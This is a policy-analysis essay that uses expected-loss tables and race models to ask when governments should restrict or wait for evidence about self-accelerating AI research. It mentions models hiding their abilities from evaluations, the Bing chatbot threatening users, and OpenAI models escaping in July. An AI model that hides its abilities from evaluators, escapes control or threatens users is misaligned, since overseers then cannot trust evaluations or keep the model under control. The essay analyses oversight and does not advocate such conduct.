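Reassuring results bring a different danger, which is that governments may trust them too much. Experts convened by California's governor warned that evaluations "may be interpreted (potentially undesirably) as safety assurances", and supporters of the bill cite this warning in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The earlier government with a prior of 20% restricts research by default and expects the 80%/20% evaluation to save it 32 units. Suppose, however, that the models have learned to hide their abilities and the true detection rate is only 40%.

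| What the government does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Restricts without the evaluation | 120 |
| Follows the evaluation, if it catches 80% of dangers | 88 |
| Follows the evaluation, if it catches 40% of dangers | 152 |

The evaluation now leaves the government 32 units worse off instead of better off. After a reassuring result, officials think the probability of danger is 5.9%. It is really 15.8%, which is high enough that they should still restrict the research. A government with a prior of 10% can't lose in this way, because it would have let the research continue anyway. False reassurance is therefore most harmful to governments that have already decided to restrict research, or would do so without the evaluation.

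Finally, reporting may replace action, because ministers who have passed a reporting law can say they are dealing with the problem. If this made the government with a 10% prior less likely to restrict dangerous research by ten percentage points, that government would lose an expected 8 units. Winter and Bullock expect no such conflict, and they urge people who want stricter rules to support the cheap measures while campaigning for more. California's experience so far fits their view, since lawmakers proposed limits on research little more than a year after SB 53 became law. However, the summer's incidents probably contributed more to that proposal than the law did.

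### When rivals learn about each other

Companies also read public reports, and may respond by taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

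Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. The result depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capabilities.** If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so it gains εes/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the extra risk in those cases costs it ε/2. The two balance when s = µ/2e, which is 1 here. Both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.
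- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A weak team cuts corners to make up for its weakness. With two teams, the best safety level for a team with capability x is x/(1 + e), or x/2 here. The stronger team always wins, but it may still be weak, and the average chance of disaster is 33%.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). To make overtaking pointless, the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is 42%.

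AI companies know a lot about their own progress, so the last two cases are the most relevant. Publishing everyone's capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42% here, but it can also lower the risk. The next table applies the model's formulas to other values.

| Enmity e | Capability range µ | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
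| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the lower two rows, teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more relative to ability. Publishing capabilities then helps, because a team that finds it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

The model assumes that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager allow for luck in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the danger of discovering a small one. They also note that not knowing a rival's progress can drive a race. The United States kept working on the atomic bomb despite some physicists' safety fears, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.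 But self-acceleration could make the original model more realistic, because a small lead in AI research might quickly grow into a large one.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers one decision maker whose evidence doesn't change how anyone else behaves. A team that secretly learned its rival's capability could expect to do at least as well as before. The harm arises because both teams learn each other's capability, each knows that the other has learned, and both change their precautions.

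### When rivals learn about the danger

Information about the danger itself can also help or harm. In Conitzer's two-player game, each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives that player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players, so if both start, each gets 1 − 2r.

When r is below 1/2, both players gain from starting. When r is between 1/2 and 1, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each is better off starting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither started. When r is above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither starts.

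Conitzer assumes that the players know r. Suppose instead that r has two equally likely values and a public evaluation could reveal the true one. The expected payoff for each player would be:

| What the players know | r is 1/4 or 3/2 | r is 3/4 or 9/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average | −0.75 | 0 |
| The true value | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first case, the evaluation prevents a harmful race and allows a beneficial one. In the second, the average is so high that neither player would start racing without the evaluation. Learning that r is only 3/4 sets off a race that leaves each of them half a unit worse off. The players would be better off without the evaluation, even though it is free and perfectly accurate.

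A government with authority over both players could use the same result safely. On learning that r is 3/4, it would forbid both from starting, so neither would lose anything. Rival countries have no such authority above them, so partly reassuring news is more dangerous between them than between companies in one country.

### Does confidential reporting solve the problem?

If companies report to a government but not to each other, the government gets the evidence without rivals learning how close the race is. In the first example, the risk of disaster stays at 33% instead of rising to 42%. The government can also use the reports to enforce a minimum level of safety. If that minimum were 0.8, the risk could not exceed 20%.

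Even without leaks, companies could learn some of what officials keep secret about their rivals. If officials suddenly limited one company, its rivals could guess that it had pulled ahead. Companies also learn about each other from product releases and from staff who change jobs. Officials could reveal less by applying the same rule to every leading company and publishing safety practices sooner than figures on progress. IFP generally prefers public disclosure, but the race model is a good reason to keep recent figures on each company's pace confidential.

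Confidential reporting solves much less of the problem between countries, because each government is a competitor as well as a regulator. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to learn more about Chinese AI development and wants the two countries to prepare ways to verify each other's restraint. If the US learned only that China was close behind, it might cut corners to stay ahead.

Proof of restraint could have the opposite effect. Conitzer also considers a disaster that would strike everyone, where a second project adds no danger. With r = 3/2, a player does best by holding back if the other holds back. If the other has already started, starting too improves the player's payoff from −3/2 to −1/2. Each player therefore has a strong reason to want proof that the other hasn't started, and to offer proof that it hasn't either.

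## When is more evidence not worth the delay?

While a government waits for a test result, a dangerous model might escape, or the key research method might spread to countries that won't restrict it. The delay risk, q, is the chance that restriction can no longer prevent any harm by the time the result arrives.

The government with a 10% prior expects to lose 54 units if it can see the 80%/20% evaluation immediately. In 8% of cases the danger is real and the evaluation catches it. If the restriction then comes too late, the loss is 1,000 instead of 200. The expected loss from waiting is therefore

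54 + 64q

compared with 100 for the best immediate choice, which is to let the research continue. Waiting for the result pays until q reaches about 72%.

The government can be this patient because it was going to let the research continue anyway, so waiting hardly changes what it does. Above 72%, the evaluation is useless but harmless, because the government can ignore the result.

A government with a prior of 30% is in a very different position. Its best immediate choice is to restrict, for an expected loss of 130. An instant evaluation would reduce that only to 122, because it helps only by showing that some restrictions are unnecessary. The danger is real and the evaluation catches it in 24% of cases, so waiting costs

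122 + 192q

and pays only while q is below about 4.2%. This government gives up protection while it waits, in return for a small expected gain.

| Prior | Best immediate choice | Its expected loss | Expected loss from waiting | Waiting pays while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Continue | 50 | 37 + 32q | 41% |
| 10% | Continue | 100 | 54 + 64q | 72% |
| 20% | Restrict | 120 | 88 + 128q | 25% |
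| 30% | Restrict | 130 | 122 + 192q | 4.2% |

The limit falls quickly once the prior passes the decision threshold of 11.1%. A government that restricts by default gains (1 − p)(1 − f)C from lifting needless restrictions, but loses p(1 − d)H from false reassurance and pdHq from waiting. As the prior rises, the gain shrinks and both losses grow.

### From months to delay risk

If restriction has the same chance m of becoming useless each month, the delay risk after t months is

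q = 1 − (1 − m)ᵗ

Nobody has measured m for AI, so the rates below are invented.

| Monthly risk | Wait | Delay risk | Loss from waiting, 10% prior | Loss from waiting, 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 months | 3.0% | 56 | 128 |
| 1% | 18 months | 16.5% | 65 | 154 |
| 5% | 3 months | 14.3% | 63 | 149 |
| 5% | 18 months | 60.3% | 93 | 238 |

The government with a 10% prior should wait in all four cases, since each loss is below 100. The government with a 30% prior should wait only in the first case, where it gains about 2 units. Eighteen months is a realistic delay because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take that long to start.

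A constant monthly risk is probably too optimistic if AI progress is accelerating. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a month and doubles every four months, which is how fast the length of tasks AI can complete has recently been doubling. The delay risk would still be only about 4% over three months, but it would be about 70% over 18 months. The evaluation's value to the government with a 10% prior would then fall from 46 units to about 1.

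### Restricting while testing

A government can also restrict the research now, run the evaluation and lift the restriction if the result is reassuring. Suppose a needless temporary restriction causes a loss of 10 units, compared with 100 for a lasting one. With a 30% prior, in 56% of cases the research is harmless and the evaluation is reassuring, so the temporary restriction adds 5.6 units to the expected loss, raising it from 122 to 127.6.

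That is slightly better than the 130 for restricting without a test, and it doesn't depend on q, because the restriction is already in place while the evaluators work. Restricting during the test beats waiting once q is above about 2.9%, which is almost exactly the risk from a three-month wait at 1% a month.

The government with a 10% prior would lose 61.2 units by restricting while it tests. It should therefore prefer a temporary restriction to waiting if q is above about 11%. It would not choose a lasting restriction on the same evidence, because that requires a probability of danger above 11.1%, but a short pause can make sense at a lower probability.

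But the pause has to be short. If three months of needless restriction does 10 units of harm and the harm grows steadily, it passes 14 units after about four months. From then on, the government with a 30% prior would do better to restrict and skip the evaluation.

Governments may also fail to lift a restriction when they should. Officials could fear blame for a later accident, or rivals of the restricted companies could lobby to keep it. This matters little to the government with a 30% prior, which at worst ends up with the lasting restriction it would otherwise have chosen. It matters more to a government with a 10% prior. If q is 20%, restricting while testing leaves that government about 6 units better off than waiting, but an 11% chance that the restriction becomes permanent would cancel the gain.

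Recent cases suggest that a government can impose a restriction on AI and lift it within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. But these restrictions concerned who could use finished models. A cap on research would be harder to verify, and a company could permanently lose ground to its rivals.

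### A rule and its limits

These results suggest that a government should usually test first if the evidence so far doesn't justify restriction, and consider a short pause only when the delay risk is substantial. If the evidence does justify restriction, they suggest that the government should restrict while it tests, provided it can easily lift the restriction. It should leave the research unrestricted during the test only if the answer will come quickly and the delay risk is very low.

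The exact limits depend on how accurate the test is. If the government with a 30% prior ran two independent 80%/20% evaluations at the same time, its expected loss with no delay would fall to 94.8, and waiting would be worthwhile for q up to about 15%, instead of 4.2%. Running them one after the other would double the wait whenever the government needed both. Officials facing a high delay risk should therefore pay to run tests in parallel, even if some prove unnecessary.

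The rule treats q and the test's accuracy as independent, but they are probably related. A danger that develops over years leaves a lot of evidence, while one that develops in weeks may leave almost none. An evaluation could detect 80% of dangers overall and still miss most of the fast ones, for which a late restriction does the least good. Using its average accuracy would then make waiting look safer than it is.

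A restriction can also make some evidence impossible to collect. If a cap holds research at its current pace, nobody can observe whether the speed-up from AI would have kept growing. Researchers could still run swap tests on existing models and check how well people oversee AI's work. A government that restricts research while testing continues should choose evaluations that don't require the restricted research to go on.

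Finally, a decision to restrict now may not take effect immediately. One country can quickly order its own companies to stop, but a verified international halt could take years to arrange. Until the halt takes effect, the research continues and the risk from delay keeps growing, even if the government has already decided.

### Learning while habitats disappear

Ecologists have studied a similar choice, because habitats can vanish while they survey them. *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge* (Grantham, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) used records of proteas, a family of flowering plants. The records covered 40,000 plots and 381 species in South Africa's Fynbos region, according to the blog post *Conserve now or wait for the data?* (2009).

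Grantham and colleagues used computer simulations to model 20 years of habitat protection and loss. The simulated planners began with no information about where proteas grew and learned more each year. The researchers compared how many proteas ended up in protected areas and how many survived in the wider landscape. Surveying for more than two years rarely improved the results. When the delay was too long, planners could sometimes do better by using a habitat map they had from the start.

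A crude early indicator of self-acceleration, such as a rough test of research judgment, is like the habitat map, and using it today may be better than waiting for a precise measure. The first surveys were the most useful, and similarly, a government that knows almost nothing about what happens inside AI companies can probably learn a lot from its first reports.

But the conservation planners already knew that protecting habitat was worthwhile and only had to choose where. That makes them more like the government with a 30% prior than one that doubts whether it should restrict at all. They also had a record of how fast habitat was disappearing, so they could estimate how much they would lose by waiting. The two-year figure is specific to proteas and can't be used to estimate how many months a government has for AI.

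Later work links the best waiting time to the speed of the loss. The Wildlife Society describes a model, tested on koalas and the northern abalone (a sea snail), in which less learning is better when habitat is disappearing quickly and more is better when the loss is slow. *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters* (Martin, Camaclang and colleagues, 2017) calculates a date by which protection of the abalone's habitat must begin, despite the remaining uncertainty, to avoid an unacceptable risk of extinction. A government could likewise set a date on which it will restrict self-accelerating AI unless it has received specified reassuring evidence. Companies would then have a reason to supply that evidence sooner.

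Waiting can also be better for nature. *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline* examines forest restoration for birds in South Australia's Mount Lofty Ranges and Paraguay's Atlantic Forest. In both places, past habitat loss will eventually kill off species that are still alive (an extinction debt). Delaying much of the spending produced better results, and sooner, than spending it all at the start. In the meantime, money can grow, and people can learn and build the capacity to do the work.

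AI regulators could benefit from waiting in the same way, since they lack staff, tests and verification tools. The benefit depends on whether they use the time to acquire these, and whether their abilities grow faster than the danger. If AI progress is compounding, the danger may grow at least as fast as their abilities.

### Patients who can't wait for the trial

A closer parallel is a health service deciding whether to adopt a promising new drug. A trial could show that the drug doesn't work, but patients need treatment before the trial ends. *The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment* (Eckermann and Willan, 2008) compares adopting a treatment without a trial, delaying it until a trial is complete, and adopting it while running a trial.

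The government with a 30% prior has these same options, with restriction corresponding to the new treatment. Eckermann and Willan show that if the health service can't reverse its decision, it should delay only when the trial's expected value of sample information exceeds its expected cost, including the benefit that waiting patients lose. In the AI example, the information is worth 8 units and the expected loss from waiting is 192q, so delay is worthwhile only if q is below 4.2%.

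If the health service can reverse its decision, it may do best to adopt the treatment during the trial. Any loss from reversing makes this option less valuable, because reversal is worthwhile less often and gains less when it is. Similarly, if lifting an AI restriction meant losing 4 units, perhaps because research teams had broken up, the government with a 30% prior would no longer have its small advantage from restricting while testing.

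Eckermann and Willan's companion paper, *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008), corrects a common error in valuing trials. Analysts used to count everyone who would need the treatment in the coming years and subtract only the patients in the trial. They should also have subtracted the patients treated outside the trial before its results came in. Suppose 10,000 people a year will need a treatment for ten years, and a trial of 2,000 people takes four years. The old method gives 98,000 people who could benefit from the results, but only 60,000 will need treatment after the trial ends. Correcting the error lowers the estimated value of trials, and the best trial size also tends to be smaller.

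The length of the trial is uncertain too. *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information* (Hall, Edlin and colleagues, 2012) simulated a hypothetical breast cancer trial of 2,000 patients that could report only after 388 of them had relapsed or died. The better the drug worked, the longer that would take, and the trial might not report within the drug's useful life. The standard method overstated the value of the research whenever the research was worth doing, even with the cost of the trial set to zero.

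An AI evaluation can run late because access to a model is slow or a benchmark turns out to be saturated. If a test is equally likely to take 3 or 18 months, a monthly risk of 1% gives an average delay risk of about 10%. The government with a 30% prior would accept a reliable three-month wait but should refuse this uncertain one.

*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart, 2024) applied these ideas to a real decision about a drug combination for advanced kidney cancer. When Britain's drug assessors reviewed the combination, only 156 of the 861 patients in the main trial had died, so nobody knew how much longer it would keep people alive. Of 229 assessments of new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022, 69% similarly relied on trials in which fewer than half the patients had died.

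Vervaart assumed a price at which the drug combination was just worth buying, and found that the best choice was to approve it immediately and reconsider after 18 more months of data. But if withdrawing approval took an extra six months, it became better to wait for the data before approving it. If the price of one of the two drugs fell by half, it became better to approve the combination outright, even if nobody could withdraw approval later.

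Vervaart notes that Britain often approves cancer drugs conditionally, but that the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany have found it hard to stop paying for drugs they approved this way. AI restrictions that governments call temporary could be similarly hard to lift. An expiry date would help, because a restriction would then end unless officials renewed it.

The medical comparison fails because the losses arrive differently. Patients fall ill one after another, so a late trial still helps everyone who becomes ill afterwards, whereas a late restriction on AI might help nobody. Health services also know roughly how many patients they will have next year, while officials can only guess at q.

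### The price of late answers about the climate

Nordhaus and Popp (1997), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, estimated the value of resolving uncertainties about global warming sooner. They used a probabilistic version of an economic climate model and five ways of calculating the value. They found that getting the answers earlier was worth between $1 billion and $2 billion for each year gained. Resolving two uncertainties, the damage from climate change and the cost of reducing emissions, accounted for 75% of the value of better knowledge.

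Those two unknowns closely resemble H and C, which set the decision threshold for AI. The result suggests that governments should study the effects of a restriction as well as the danger. For example, they could find out now how much a cap on computing power would slow research and how much it would cost.

The climate estimate for each year of delay doesn't carry over to an intelligence explosion. Governments can change their climate policies many times over several decades, and cutting emissions later still prevents some of the damage. A late answer costs money but is rarely useless, so q is small for climate policy. People who expect gradual AI progress can reasonably borrow from the climate case.

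### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence might adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence carries delay risk, because a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting early can entrench ineffective measures. This adds the risk that a government never lifts a bad restriction.

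Neither description of the dilemma shows whether acting early or waiting is worse, and the answer depends on a government's default policy. The 2025 report mentions two approaches that may reduce the problem. Some frameworks require safeguards once new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The first approach suits a government that would otherwise let the research continue, and the second suits one that would otherwise restrict it.

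### Is the demand for evidence a delaying tactic?

Several prominent people have argued that governments shouldn't restrict AI before they have strong evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote and dispute many of them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In 2024 Rep. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties and partly because they worried about American competitiveness. They were therefore arguing both that danger was unlikely and that restriction would do a lot of harm.

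Bommasani and colleagues, in an article that Casper and colleagues criticize, argue more narrowly that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if governments pursue "highly committal policy". Weaker evidence could still justify reports and tests, and perhaps a restriction that is easy to lift. The calculation supports them to that extent, since a government should need more evidence for a costly, lasting restriction than for a short pause.

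Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI isn't meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimates. The enormous gap between experts' forecasts supports them. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to let the research continue. Given its views on C and H, continuing is the better choice only if the probability is below some level, so either choice relies on a judgment about it, even if nobody writes that judgment down.

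All these statements date from 2024, before most of the evidence appeared that AI was speeding up its own development. That newer evidence weakens the claim that there is no evidence to act on, though it doesn't show that the speed-up will be dangerous.

Casper and colleagues reply that governments can't treat the existing evidence as neutral, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. A disaster without precedent also leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

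Casper and colleagues also describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook". In past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries funded doubtful research and insisted that the evidence was too weak to justify action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should act on tobacco only with "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues set his words beside recent statements about AI and invite readers to guess which is which.

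The tobacco comparison shows that people with something to lose can demand evidence to delay action, but not that any particular demand is wrong. Doctors already had strong evidence in 1965 that smoking caused cancer, while nobody has yet seen self-acceleration cause a catastrophe. The comparison is more useful for thinking about q, because AI companies hold most of the evidence, can influence how long a government has to wait for it, and profit in the meantime.

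Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that ignorance about the risks is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because governments need those rules to get the evidence. In the example, if the monthly risk is 1%, a law that cut the wait for evidence from 18 months to 3 would be worth about 9 units to the government with a 10% prior. Most people who want strong evidence before any restriction could support such a law without changing that view.

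### Preparing to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of leading AI companies, is mainly about being able to restrict AI development in time. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They see "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

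Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want the US government to help prepare for coordination and aren't calling for a change of pace now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had to pause its training because its models escaped in July.

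Such preparation is valuable because it lowers the risk from delay. Suppose an evaluation takes three months and a verified international restriction takes another two years to set up. At a monthly risk of 1%, the total risk from delay is about 24%. If governments had built the tools beforehand and could restrict as soon as the evaluation raised an alarm, the total risk would be 3%. The difference is worth about 13 units to the government with a 10% prior, even if it never uses the tools.

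Someone who thinks restriction is premature could therefore still want governments to prepare for it. The main objection is that a government with the tools to slow AI might use them unnecessarily. That worry is reasonable, but the letter's opponents would have to show that this risk outweighs the value of being ready.

IFP goes further by proposing what should happen once AI research passes a dangerous threshold. It thinks agreeing on concrete thresholds could bring different camps together, because they partly disagree about how much AI research can speed up. A sceptic who doesn't expect AI research to pass the threshold has little to lose by accepting a rule that applies only above it.

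The threshold is still a compromise. A government with a prior of 1% needs very strong evidence before it should restrict, but one with a prior of 30% would act on much less and runs the risk of delay while it waits for the stronger evidence. IFP asks how long policymakers would have to choose a response if capabilities kept growing exponentially. In its most worrying scenarios, capability jumps as large as the one seen with Claude Mythos come weekly or even daily, and quarterly reports would be far too slow.

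IFP's version of pacing is also meant to reduce C by redirecting people and chips instead of leaving them idle. Whether that works depends on how easily a company can turn one kind of research into another.

### Restricting first

Some politicians would restrict the research now. Rep. Ro Khanna told CNBC in September 2026 that AI posed a "civilizational extinction risk". *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes his planned Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement and models that rewrite their own main goals or the systems that contain them and switch them off. The ban would last until the federal government had safeguards ready and a new agency gave its approval. The agency would also license the training and use of leading models and place independent auditors inside the companies.

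The ban resembles restricting while testing, because auditors would collect evidence during it. But the ban would end only when the agency and its rules were ready. If that took years, a needless ban could do nearly as much harm as a permanent one. California's SB 27 is closer to the temporary option in the example, since the state would review its cap every quarter.

A government with a 30% prior expects to lose 130 units if it imposes an open-ended ban and 300 if it never restricts, so the ban is still better than doing nothing. With a 10% prior, the government should prefer to wait for evidence or try a short pause. Much of the argument over Khanna's plan is therefore about which prior is right.

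The other large disagreement is over foreign competition. If research abroad continued and a national ban prevented only half as much harm, H would fall from 800 to 400 and the decision threshold would rise from 11.1% to 20%. Khanna's plan asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use export controls to make China and other rivals less likely to build dangerous AI. If those efforts failed, the case for a ban would be much weaker.

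Few of these people give numbers, but their arguments suggest roughly where they differ:

| Position | Probability of danger | Cost of restriction | Delay risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence before restriction | Low, or impossible to estimate | High, especially if rivals continue | Gets little attention |
| Casper and colleagues | High enough to investigate urgently | Low for process rules | High, and companies can prolong the wait |
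| *Pacing the Frontier* | A real risk | High for a company or country that slows down alone | High unless governments prepare |
| IFP | Uncertain but serious | High for a broad slowdown, lower for a targeted one | Unknown, and important to estimate |
| Khanna | High enough to act now | Worth paying | High |

Disagreement about delay risk may be the easiest of these to narrow, because parts of that risk don't depend on predicting what AI will do. Officials could measure how long it takes to stop research at a large company, how many months behind its closest foreign rivals are, and how well it protects its models from theft. With the prior probability of danger fixed at 30%, raising q from 1% to 10% changes the best choice from waiting to restricting while testing.
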